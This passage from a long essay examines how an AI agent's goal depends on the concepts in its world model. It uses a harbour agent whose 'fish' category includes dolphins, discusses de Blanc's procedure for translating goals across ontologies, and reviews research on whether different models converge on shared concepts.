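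Merging two categories can erase a distinction that the goal depends on. Suppose the agent begins with the biologist's concept and counts only true fish, but further training merges fish and dolphins into one category of streamlined swimmers. Saving 12 tuna now has the same description as saving 4 tuna and 8 dolphins, although the old scores were 12 and 4. Any goal function that takes only these descriptions as input must give both outcomes the same score. The engineer can't recover the old goal by rewriting the goal chip until she restores the distinction on the other chip.

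Abel and Ho discuss a similar limit that comes from the form of a goal rather than its concepts. They ask which goals can be expressed in a given form. A *Markov* reward function, for example, depends only on the agent's most recent state. Abel, Ho and five colleagues showed earlier that in any environment of a certain standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no Markov reward function captures. An agent with coarse concepts also can't express some goals, but for a simpler reason. Its goal function can't respond to differences that its concepts leave out.

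Even when a suitable goal function exists for a large new ontology, finding it is a separate problem, and training may not succeed. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) studied machine learning systems in which one model passes its output to another. Improving the first model sometimes made the whole system worse, even after the researchers retrained the second. In some cases the second model was too simple to use the improved output. In others it could have learned to use the output with more training examples. Although the second model in these systems was not a goal, an agent that learned its goal function from examples could run into the same problem when its concepts improve.

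### The form and meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics, and it fits the harbour example well. Two sentences can differ in grammar but describe the same event, and they argue that goals also have a form and a meaning. Rewards and values belong to the form, because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They take the meaning of a goal to be an ordering of policies from better to worse. For example, the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more differ in form but have roughly the same meaning.

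Abel and Ho are mostly interested in changes to a goal's form that preserve its meaning. Correcting the harbour agent's concept instead changes the goal function's meaning, because plan A now ranks above plan B. Its form stays the same, since the chip still holds the same fish counter.

This sense of "meaning" differs somewhat from the ordinary one. In a harbour with no dolphins, the correction wouldn't change how the agent ranks policies. The goal would then have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense, although a biologist might say that the agent had learned what a fish is. The ranking of policies also depends on ordinary facts. If the agent discovers that plan B needs a gate that has rusted shut, it will prefer plan A, but its effective goal will be the same. To find out whether the effective goal has changed, we should therefore ask how the agent ranks situations in the world, and gambles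 over them, rather than plans.

A world model can also change without affecting what the goal means. Abel and Ho give the example of someone driving to a new destination in a familiar town. She knows where all the bike paths are, but she can leave them out of her mental map because cars can't use them. She ranks the routes just as she would with the full map.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define this idea precisely in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model predicts the rewards and next states after each action. Planning uses the model to update an estimate of how good each state is. The new estimate is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and estimates if they produce the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every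 other way.

A planner that needs only a few policies and estimates can use many different models. Suppose an environment has ten states, four actions and known rewards. Specifying how the actions lead from one state to another takes 360 independent numbers. Grimm and colleagues derive a limit on how much a model can vary while still giving correct updates. With four independent policies, the model can vary in up to 200 dimensions if there are five independent estimates, but if there are ten, only the true model gives correct updates.

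Grimm and colleagues compare models that use the same set of states, but we can apply their idea to concept maps. Two maps are equivalent for a goal function u if u gives every situation the same score under both. Maps that are equivalent for one goal may not be equivalent for another. Merging seals and sea lions into one category makes no difference to an agent that counts fish, but it does to one that is supposed to protect only seals. An engineer who has checked that a concept edit is safe for one goal will therefore have to check it again if she changes the goal.

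### Changing the goal leaves the knowledge alone

So far, the edits have all been to φ. If the engineer instead replaces u with a function v that counts seals, the effective goal becomes v(φ(w)). This changes the agent's goal without changing φ.

Editing the goal function therefore doesn't change what the agent knows, but editing the concept map can change what the agent promotes. Similarly, if a will leaves a house to "my nearest relative", rewriting the will doesn't change the law of kinship. But if the legislature changes the legal definition of a relative, someone else may inherit the house under the same will.

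The asymmetry is clear in the mathematics, but it has practical limits. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should build its model around how it will use that model. They show that choosing a model for the best overall predictions can miss one that would have been exactly right for planning. An agent built on their advice might learn only the distinctions its goal needs. If the harbour agent had learned only what it needed for counting fish, it might class seals with driftwood. The engineer could install the seal counter without changing φ, but it wouldn't work until she taught the agent the concept of a seal.

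It can also be hard to tell which part of a trained agent is the goal function. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that had learned to play the survival game Crafter. Its *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The researchers changed one detail of a state, kept everything else fixed, and recorded how the estimate changed. After long training, the estimates reflected what the agent needed for particular achievements, what raised or lowered its health, and the finite amount of reward in the game. An engineer who mistook the value function for the goal and replaced it would also remove a lot of knowledge. This doesn't refute the asymmetry, because the asymmetry concerns a function that scores a situation, while a value function forecasts future reward. But in a real agent, the value function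 may not be the part that an engineer can safely replace.

We could instead count the agent's concept of a fish as part of its goal to save fish, so that correcting the concept would edit the goal. The separation would then fail for a different reason. The goal and the knowledge would overlap, because the agent also uses that concept to predict where animals will swim and how long they can last in shallow water. The engineer could give the goal chip its own copy of the concept. Later corrections to the agent's knowledge would not reach that copy, for better or worse, and the goal chip would then contain some knowledge about animals.

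### How the two objections differ

The neuron-mixing objection and the concept-dependence argument both imply that we can't fully separate an AI's goal from its knowledge, but their reasons and remedies are different.

| | Neuron-mixing objection | Concept-dependence argument |
|---|---|---|
| **What the goal and the knowledge share** | Neurons and weights | Concepts, because the goal uses categories from the world model |
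| **Level** | How the network stores the two | What the goal counts as success |
| **What would remove the problem** | A change of basis, a faithful decomposition of the network, or training that keeps the two apart | A goal that uses no learned concepts, concepts that never change, or a matching change in u whenever they do |
| **What remains afterwards** | The effective goal still changes when the concepts it uses change | The same neurons may still carry both the goal and the knowledge |

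Tools for taking networks apart are still useful for dealing with concept dependence. An engineer who can read the harbour agent's features can see that the fish counter relies on a category that includes dolphins, and predict what will happen if she corrects that category. Lang and Forré also point out that sparse autoencoders resemble their ontology translations, because both use linear maps from one set of features to another. So these tools may help an engineer foresee a change in the effective goal and perhaps reverse it, but they don't stop the goal from depending on the concepts.

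Concept dependence and mixing can each occur without the other. The harbour agent with two chips has only concept dependence. The agent with two neurons, which hold g + k and g − k, can be changed to have only mixing. Suppose k is still its estimate of the water level, but g is now the value it puts on each unit of charge that its battery meter shows. The neurons still mix the goal and the knowledge, but the goal refers only to a meter reading, which is a raw input. The agent could reorganise all its concepts of fish, water and boats, and the same readings would still count as success.

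## When does editing a concept change the goal and not just a belief?

Every agent acts differently when it learns something. A runner who learns that stretching prevents injuries starts to stretch, and nobody thinks she has a new goal. A critic of the concept-dependence argument can say the same of the harbour agent, which switched from plan B to plan A because it learned that dolphins aren't fish. The critic says that if this counts as a change of goal, then all learning does.

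The critic is right that a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the goal changed. Suppose the engineer leaves the concept of a fish alone but tells the agent that plan B's rusty gate will open only half the time. Plan B is now worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the agent switches to plan A, just as it did when she corrected the concept, but this time only its belief about the gate has changed.

### Ranking complete outcomes

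To tell these cases apart, the engineer can describe two outcomes completely and compare how the agent ranks them before and after her edit. In one outcome, 10 tuna live. In the other, 4 tuna and 8 dolphins live. The news about the rusty gate changes a belief but leaves the scores at 10 and 12, so the agent would still choose the outcome with the dolphins if it were certain to get it. Redrawing the category "fish" changes the scores to 10 and 4, which reverses the ranking, so that edit changes the effective goal.

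The descriptions have to be complete because the value of an incomplete one depends on what the agent believes. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains this using a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = Des(A) · P(A | A or B) + Des(B) · P(B | A or B)

Des stands for desirability, and P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that A or B is true. "The agent tries plan B" is true whether the plan works, which is worth 12, or fails, which is worth 0. When the chance of success falls from 1 to 0.5, the desirability of trying falls from 12 to 6, although the agent cares about the animals as much as before. To remove the effect of beliefs, Schwarz looks at maximally specific propositions, which leave no question open.

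The engineer also has to describe outcomes without relying on the concept she is editing. If she asks the agent to compare "twelve fish live" with "ten fish live", it will prefer twelve both before and after the correction, because the goal chip still counts fish. She could instead list the anatomy and position of every animal, or show the agent complete footage.

If the agent reverses its ranking of one pair of outcomes, its effective goal has changed. But even if it ranks that pair as before, it may rank another pair differently. It may also rank every pair as before but accept different risks, as it did with the gamble on 7 tuna and 3 dolphins. A thorough engineer would therefore test many pairs, along with gambles with stated odds.

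### Sorting the edits

The table applies the test to several kinds of edit. In each case the agent starts with its original concept, which includes dolphins.

| Edit | Score if 10 tuna live | Score if 4 tuna and 8 dolphins live | Ranking of this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No edit** | 10 | 12 | Dolphin outcome higher |
| **Fact about means:** the gate in plan B is rusty | 10 | 12 | Same |
| **Boundary:** dolphins move from "fish" to "mammals" | 10 | 4 | Reversed |
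| **Split:** "fish" becomes "true fish" and "dolphins", and the goal counts both | 10 | 12 | Same |
| **Split:** the same two categories, but the goal counts only true fish | 10 | 4 | Reversed |
| **Merge:** "fish" takes in jellyfish | 10 | 12 | Same, but other pairs reverse |
| **Deletion:** the agent loses the concept "fish" | 0 | 0 | Tied |

New facts about how to achieve an outcome can change an agent's plans, but they never change how it ranks outcomes. Changing what counts as part of a category changes that ranking only if the agent's goal uses the category.

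When a concept is split, the goal can still cover both new categories or only one, because the split doesn't determine how the goal function should treat them. People once used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two minerals. A review of the philosopher Joseph LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* compares this case with whales. Experts decided that whales were not fish and persuaded the public to agree, but nobody encouraged the public to use the word "jade" differently. A collector who wanted jade could go on wanting both minerals. An engineer who splits "fish" has to decide whether the goal will still include dolphins, as the collector's included both minerals, or exclude them, as the public came to exclude whales from "fish".

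The merge with jellyfish doesn't change the scores of the two outcomes in the table, because neither contains any jellyfish. But an outcome in which 5 tuna and 20 jellyfish live now scores 25 instead of 5, which ranks it above both. An engineer who tested only outcomes with tuna and dolphins would miss this.

Deletion removes the agent's preference rather than replacing it. The counter finds nothing to count, so every outcome scores 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, though it may still know a great deal about tides and gates. If the chip returns an error instead of 0, the outcomes can't be ranked at all. Deleting the concept of rust would instead make the agent's predictions about old gates worse, but the agent would still prefer 12 living animals to 10.

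### What does "fish" refer to?

The critic can accept that the ranking reversed and still deny that the goal changed. Perhaps the agent always wanted to save fish and was wrong about which animals were fish.

This reply draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a word for a natural kind, such as "gold" or "tiger", doesn't get its reference from the description speakers have in mind. On Kripke's account, someone picks out a sample and names the kind it belongs to, and other people then borrow the name. The word applies to everything of that kind, even if nobody knows yet what its members have in common. This is *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

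For example, doctors used to pronounce some patients dead who had severe catalepsy, which can leave a person rigid and unresponsive. These patients fitted the doctors' description of a dead person, but they would have revived. The doctors were still wrong, because "dead" never meant "fits the description doctors currently use".

If the agent's concept of a fish works like this, its goal was to save real fish. It scored the outcome with the dolphins at 12 because it miscounted, and the engineer's edit helps it pursue the goal it already had. But "fish" might instead mean any streamlined, finned animal that lives in the water, because that is the agent's description of a fish. Dolphins fit that description, so the agent made no mistake, and an engineer who replaces the description gives it a new goal.

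LaPorte (2009), in *Biological Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*, describes the externalist account of biology as the received wisdom. On that account, people name kinds before they know much science, and scientists later discover what makes something a member of a kind and correct earlier speakers. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte argues instead that the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague when earlier speakers used it, and that scientists made it true by refining the meanings of the words. If the same were true of the harbour agent, its goal would have left open whether to save dolphins, and the engineer would have settled the question rather than corrected a mistake. But this account seems to fit the agent less well than it fits people who had never thought about the matter, because the agent's concept map clearly classified every dolphin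 as a fish.

Externalists also need a natural kind for "fish" to refer to, and biology may not have a suitable one. The review of LaPorte's book remarks that neither "whale" nor "fish" is a fully respectable scientific category. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes Soares's similar argument that if we define fish by ancestry, mammals are fish too, because they descend from the same lineage. An agent that understood "fish" this way would go back to scoring the outcomes at 10 and 12, and it would also have to count any person in the water as a fish.

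Many everyday categories don't follow ancestry. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* notes that some toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales, and concludes that dolphins are too small for us to call them whales. Someone who wants to see a whale probably wants to see something enormous, and learning about ancestry gives her no reason to want anything else. So even if externalism is true of "gold", some concepts in an agent's goal may have no hidden correct boundary.

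### Wanting the fish or wanting these animals

Philosophers distinguish two ways to read a sentence about what somebody wants, such as "Nadia wants to have lunch with the mayor." On the *de dicto* reading, the desire is for whatever fits the words, so Nadia wants to meet whoever holds the office. On the *de re* reading, the desire is about a particular thing or person, however we describe it, so Nadia may want to meet an old friend who happens to be the mayor. If her friend loses the next election, a *de dicto* desire will transfer to his successor, but a *de re* desire will not.

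On a *de re* reading of the harbour agent's goal, it wants these animals to live, including the dolphins, and "fish" is just a label for them. Correcting the label shouldn't affect that desire, so if the agent leaves the dolphins to die after the edit, it has lost part of its goal. On a *de dicto* reading, it wants the fish to live, whichever animals those are. Whether the edit changed the goal then depends on how the dispute about reference is resolved. The goal changed if "fish" meant whatever fitted the old description, but not if it always meant the real kind.

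The outcome-ranking test can't distinguish between these readings, because the agent's scores change the same way under each. But the right reading affects what the engineer should do next. If her edit corrected a mistake, she should keep it and look for similar mistakes, but if it removed part of the goal, she may want to undo it.

For people, a simple way to investigate is to ask about a hypothetical case. *Linguistic Paternalism* (2007) discusses a speaker called Anne, who seems to treat being a fish as part of what "whale" means. We can ask Anne to imagine that the big whale-shaped creatures in the ocean turn out to be warm-blooded, breathe oxygen and nurse their young, and that scientists class them as mammals. She may agree that whales would then be mammals, in which case being a fish was never part of what she meant. Or she may insist that she and the scientists mean different things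 by the word.

The engineer could try something similar with the harbour agent before she edits its concept map. She would show it that dolphins have lungs, warm blood and milk, and see whether it still counts them as fish. Some agents might have a rule for revising the category, such as following the biologists or looking for whatever a set of sample fish have in common. An agent with such a rule would stop counting dolphins on its own. Its old classification was a mistake by a standard it already had, so her edit would only have made the same correction sooner. An agent without such a rule would use the new facts to predict when dolphins come up for air, but would still count them as fish.

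The harbour agent has only a counter and a category learned from footage, so nothing in its design makes its old ranking a mistake, although it was one by the harbour master's standard. Hibbard's proposal comes closer to what an externalist needs, because it specifies a person partly through photographs and leaves the agent to find the matching structure in its model. This resembles Kripke's account of naming something from a sample.

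An externalist might answer that the agent's goal depends on its history as well as its design. The engineers used the name "fish" for what they wanted counted, and they meant real fish. But the counter uses this name only to find the right category in the concept map. If the engineers had used "category 17" in both places, the agent would have saved the same animals. The externalist would have to hold that two agents with identical circuits can have different goals because their builders chose different labels. Externalists accept similar conclusions about people, so this doesn't refute them, but it does mean that knowing an agent's goal in their sense may not help us much to predict what it will do.

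### Why behaviour can't settle the question

An engineer who can't look inside the agent can't always tell from its choices whether its goal or its beliefs have changed. Suppose the agent still classes dolphins as fish, but learns that they breathe air and concludes that they can survive in a nearly empty basin until the next tide. It now expects plan A to end with 10 tuna and 8 dolphins alive, which scores 18, while plan B still scores 12. So it chooses plan A, just as it would if the engineer had taken dolphins out of the fish category.

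Beliefs and values can also compensate for each other in a more systematic way. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two worlds it is in and gives each a probability of 0.5. Action a saves 4 fish in world 1 and none in world 2, while action b saves 3 fish in world 2 and none in world 1. Their expected scores are:

a: 0.5 × 4 = 2

b: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The ratio is 4:3, and the agent chooses a. Now imagine another agent that gives world 1 twice as much weight but values each fish there half as much. Its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and its expected scores are:

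a: 2/3 × 2 = 4/3

b: 1/3 × 3 = 1

The ratio is again 4:3. The two agents will agree about every other choice too, because the second agent's expected score for any action is two-thirds of the first's. No one could tell from their choices which agent expects world 1 and which cares more about what happens there.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves this in general. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for world s, and let f(s) be what plan f brings about in that world. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of the probabilities is zero,

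Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s))

The right-hand side describes an agent with beliefs q whose values in each world are p(s)/q(s) times as large. Baccelli applies this to a traditional way of measuring belief. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of one third and values a prize twice as much if the event happens. She will be indifferent between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, and from that indifference we would wrongly infer that she gives the event a probability of one half.

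This reinterpretation works only if the agent's outcomes record which world it was in. The second agent has to value "three fish live in world 2" twice as much as "three fish live in world 1". If the goal function received only the number of fish, it would have to give both the same score. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory separates the probabilities of states of the world from the utilities of consequences. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* argues that this separation matters little technically as long as the consequences include everything the agent may care about. People often care about the state as well as what they receive. For example, an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Baccelli argues that an observer who rules out such values is making an assumption that choices alone can't confirm. The harbour agent's engineers can rule them out only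 because they know how they built the goal chip.

Demski describes a stranger version in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting Scott Garrabrant, Vladimir Nesov and earlier work by Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. He represents each event as an arrow on a graph, with the event's probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its value as the vertical coordinate, so steeper arrows represent better events. Rotating all the arrows together changes the events' probabilities and values but keeps the arrows in the same order of steepness, as long as none turns past the vertical.

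In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. Going left is therefore worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25. If we also give each path an equal probability and rotate the graph by 30 degrees, the values become about 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But her choice is now evidence about which world she is in, even though she can't influence that. Her probability of being in Left World is about 25 percent if she goes left and 69 percent if she goes right.

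Demski accepts that this is peculiar, and one commenter asks why anyone should treat it as more than a neat mathematical trick. Another answers with an example from finance. Traders price options using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which incorporate investors' attitudes to risk and so differ from their actual forecasts. Both sets of probabilities account for the same prices. This makes the trade-off between belief and value look less like a curiosity, although few people would say investors really believe the adjusted probabilities.

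The outcome-ranking test still has some use. Baccelli's method multiplies all the values in a world by the same positive number, so it can't reverse the order of two outcomes in that world, but redrawing "fish" does. If the engineer could offer the agent a choice between the two complete outcomes, both guaranteed and in the same world, its choice would reveal the change. But she would have to know facts about the agent's beliefs, namely that it believed the offer and understood what it would get.

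Choices can sometimes reveal an agent's beliefs. Baccelli shows that this is possible if the agent can influence which world comes about in enough independent ways, or if it departs from expected utility in certain ways. The proof also assumes that the value of an outcome in a given world doesn't depend on the plan that produced it. An observer can also learn an agent's beliefs if she knows its goal. Levine describes a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that variable and finds the point where the agent switches treatments. The two treatments have equal expected utility at that point, so if she knows the utilities, she can work out what the agent believes about the treatments' effects.

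The harbour agent's engineer wrote its goal function, so she may think she knows its goal well enough to use this method. Suppose she varies plan B's chance of success, tells the agent each value, and sees it switch from plan A to plan B at about 83 percent. The two plans are equal at that point for an agent that counts dolphins as fish, since 10/12 is about 0.83. But if she assumes the agent counts only true fish, plan B is worth just 0.83 × 4, or about 3.3, at the switch. To explain why the agent rates plan A no higher than that, she would have to conclude that it gives plan A only a one-in-three chance of working. She would then look for a false belief about the gates, although the agent's concept of a fish is what explains the switch.

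## Can a goal be translated into a new ontology?

When an engineer corrects the harbour agent's concept of a fish, she can rewrite the fish counter to match because she understands both the old and new categories. If an agent replaces its whole ontology while it is running, there may be nobody to rewrite its goal. The goal may not be well defined in the new ontology, and the agent can't plan until it is. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

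De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects in its model and may not appear there at all, so the goal function has no input. De Blanc proposed a procedure to translate the goal automatically.

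### De Blanc's procedure

The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A separate table gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models have different states but share actions and observations, because the agent keeps the same body.

1. Start with the old model, which has a goal function u, and the new model, which has no goal function yet.
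2. Choose a translation τ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If no single old state fits, τ can divide the probability among several. (De Blanc writes φ for this map, but it is different from the concept map φ, which starts from the world itself.)
3. Choose a second map that goes from the old states to the new ones.
4. Test the two maps by prediction. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same in the other direction, and check that the models also agree about what the agent will see.
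5. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
6. Give each new state y the average score of the old states it translates to:

u′(y) = Σ τ(x | y) · u(x), summed over all old states x

De Blanc measures mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. It is infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. The procedure matches states by their behavior rather than their names, on the assumption that two models of the same reality should have a similar structure.

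### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into a wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal function gives 1 for standing at the right end and 0 for standing anywhere else. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

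His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It settled on several different solutions, and this was the best of ten runs:

| New cell | Translation into the old corridor | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (probability 0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates the result for the five-cell model. The two ends are recovered, but cells 2 and 4 return to themselves with a probability of only about 0.72, and the middle cell with a probability of 0.28. This doesn't matter for a goal that concerns only the right end. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 3, the same translation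 would give new cell 4 a score of 1 and the middle cell a score of about 0.5.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. He says it works only for one class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous.

### Objections to the procedure

An agent would rarely need to search for a translation from scratch. The evidence that convinced the corridor agent there was a fifth cell probably also showed where it was, for instance between the second and third. Special relativity likewise came with a new rule for adding speeds that relates the new speeds to the old ones. This suggests that translation is easier than de Blanc's method makes it look.

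A more serious objection is that the translated goal may be too crude. Suppose an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 scores each position by its number. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten. If it scores each new position by its old block, positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so an agent that reaches 90 has no reason to go further. It would presumably make more sense for the score to rise with each new position.

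De Blanc's translation can divide a state among several old ones, which smooths out some of these steps. If the corridor agent had scored its four cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, his translation would score the five new cells at about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the steps are now uneven, which changes the risks the agent will take. It used to be indifferent between cell 2 and an even chance of cell 1 or cell 3. With the new cells, that gamble is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75, so the agent prefers to stay in cell 2.

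We could instead consider every new goal function that gives each block its old score on average, and pick the smoothest or simplest one. On the line of 100 positions, this would give the steady rise. However, the agent's old goal doesn't include a preference for smooth goals over jagged ones, so someone has to add it.

Another objection is that a well-built agent would never face a crisis. If an agent starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, all written in one ontology, and learns only by changing their probabilities, it can never leave that ontology. If the four-cell agent finds that it needs four steps to cross the corridor, it may conclude that its steps sometimes fail. Its goal function still applies, and it still heads for the right end. De Blanc suggests that programmers might write down a family of ontologies and translate the goal into each before they switch the agent on.

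This reply avoids the crisis, but the agent's hypotheses may fit the world badly. Its goal may then no longer refer to what its designers had in mind, even though the goal function works perfectly. The reply also doesn't help with neural networks, whose concepts change during training and for which no one has listed the alternatives in advance.

### When is a translation exact?

Suppose the agent had learned instead that its four-cell corridor contains one lamp, which can be on or off. The new model would have eight states, and the agent could translate them into the old four by ignoring the lamp. Stepping right and then translating would give the same result as translating and then stepping right. Mathematicians call a map with this property a *homomorphism*. The new ontology refines the old one while preserving its structure, and the translated goal treats every situation as the old goal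 did.

No such map exists for the five-cell corridor. In the old model, an agent that starts at the left end and takes three steps right reaches the right end. In the new model it reaches cell 4, which looks like the middle of the corridor. Any translation has to get something wrong, and de Blanc's is wrong about the middle cell. It gives an agent that steps right from there about an even chance of reaching the right end, but in the real corridor that step never gets it there.

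When every translation distorts something, the agent needs a rule for choosing the least bad one. The old goal rewarded cell 4, which was next to the right-hand wall and three steps from the left end. Those descriptions now fit different cells. The agent should go to new cell 5 if its builders wanted it beside the wall, but to new cell 4 if they wanted it at a loading hatch three steps from the entrance. De Blanc mentions stopping one step short of the end but considers it a stretch. His criterion rules it out because new cell 4 doesn't look like the end of a corridor, and the divergence penalizes that mismatch infinitely.

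That is a sensible way to match two models, but it ignores why anyone wanted the agent in cell 4. Another designer could care more about the distance from the entrance than about the view. The choice between these measures of distortion therefore seems to be a further preference, which evidence about the corridor can't settle. The choice matters less when all reasonable measures give the same translation.

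### Temperature and time

The history of physics has examples of both. People used thermometers long before physicists explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The new ontology was far more detailed, but the old concept fits into it almost exactly. In a room at a steady temperature, the temperature is proportional to the average energy with which the air molecules move around, so the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C becomes the goal of keeping that average at about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. Many arrangements of molecules correspond to the same temperature, and a heater raises the temperature and the average energy together. The match fails only for very small groups of molecules, which have no definite temperature. Quantum physics also has a concept of temperature, so the goal in de Blanc's example may be easier to translate than the atoms his agent uses to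 express it.

Time is a harder case. Suppose an agent with Newtonian concepts wants people to have as many happy years as possible. In Newton's physics, a year is the same for everyone, but in Einstein's, a clock on a ship travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light advances six years for every ten that pass on Earth.

Suppose a passenger on a fast ship lives 60 years by her own clock while 100 years pass on Earth. If the agent translates "year" as a year on Earth's calendar, she counts for 100 years, so the agent has a reason to put happy people on fast ships. If it uses each person's own clock and counts only what happens in the next century on Earth, she counts for 60 years instead of the 100 she would have had at home, so the agent has a reason to keep people there.

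At the speed of an airliner, the two translations differ by less than one part in a trillion. The agent's experience would have given it no reason to prefer either one, and nobody watching it would notice which it had adopted until fast ships became available. Most of us would probably choose the person's own clock, because we care about the happiness she experiences, but that choice is a judgement about what makes happiness valuable, which can't be derived from physics.

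### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

Distorted translations would be less worrying if most useful concepts were like temperature. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different minds that learn from the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. A goal stated in those concepts would survive most changes of ontology.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved when such a translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each explains the connection between the parts with a *latent variable*, a quantity that they infer but don't observe. Once they know its value, observing one part doesn't help them predict the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone. Wentworth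 and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*.

Temperature is one of their examples. Two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one portion barely helps us predict the other's.

The result follows because Bob's variable must carry all the information the two parts share, and that includes Alice's variable, which can be worked out from either part alone. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Each part must reveal Alice's variable for this to be guaranteed, because Bob could use either part as his own variable. Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion.

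If Alice's concept is a function f of Bob's, then her goal u translates exactly into his ontology as u(f(·)). In the harbour example, dolphins have horizontal tails and lungs, while true fish have vertical tails and gills. Either clue is enough to tell them apart, so the distinction between dolphins and fish is a natural latent for the two clues. The agent's broad category of streamlined swimmers is not a natural latent, because if we know only that an animal belongs to it, we can still infer from the tail whether the animal has lungs. An agent that fully explained this connection would have to distinguish dolphins from fish.

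However, Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Their theorem also assumes that the two agents' predictions about the parts in question agree, but an agent often changes its ontology because the old one predicted badly. The two corridor models predict different observations after three steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation between them.

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have sorted the world into likely candidates for what a word means. They also cite the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

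Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. More matched when the language model was more capable.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) disputed this interpretation, finding that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the scores that unrelated data produce. After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly match in which things they place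 near each other, but not in how far apart they place things.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the shared neighbours are weak evidence. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. With more cars to choose from, for example, a vision model may pick one in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The researchers conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

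Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because some used stricter tests than others. They point out that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, so Koepke and colleagues were applying a stricter test as well as using more data. They also attribute the loss of the trend in overall similarity at least partly to the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for searching across many layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

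Agreement about neighbours isn't enough to translate a goal, because two models may both place tuna near mackerel and dolphins near porpoises, yet draw the boundary of "fish" in different places. Most of this evidence also comes from models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind that de Blanc's procedure compares.

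### Concepts that depend on the mind

Even if minds converge on concepts such as temperature and dolphins, they may not converge on the ones people care about most. A learner picks up natural latents because they help it predict things. Humour, love and autonomy may depend on how human minds work, and an AI built differently might have no use for these concepts except to predict people. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of temperature differences or a bat's world of echoes.

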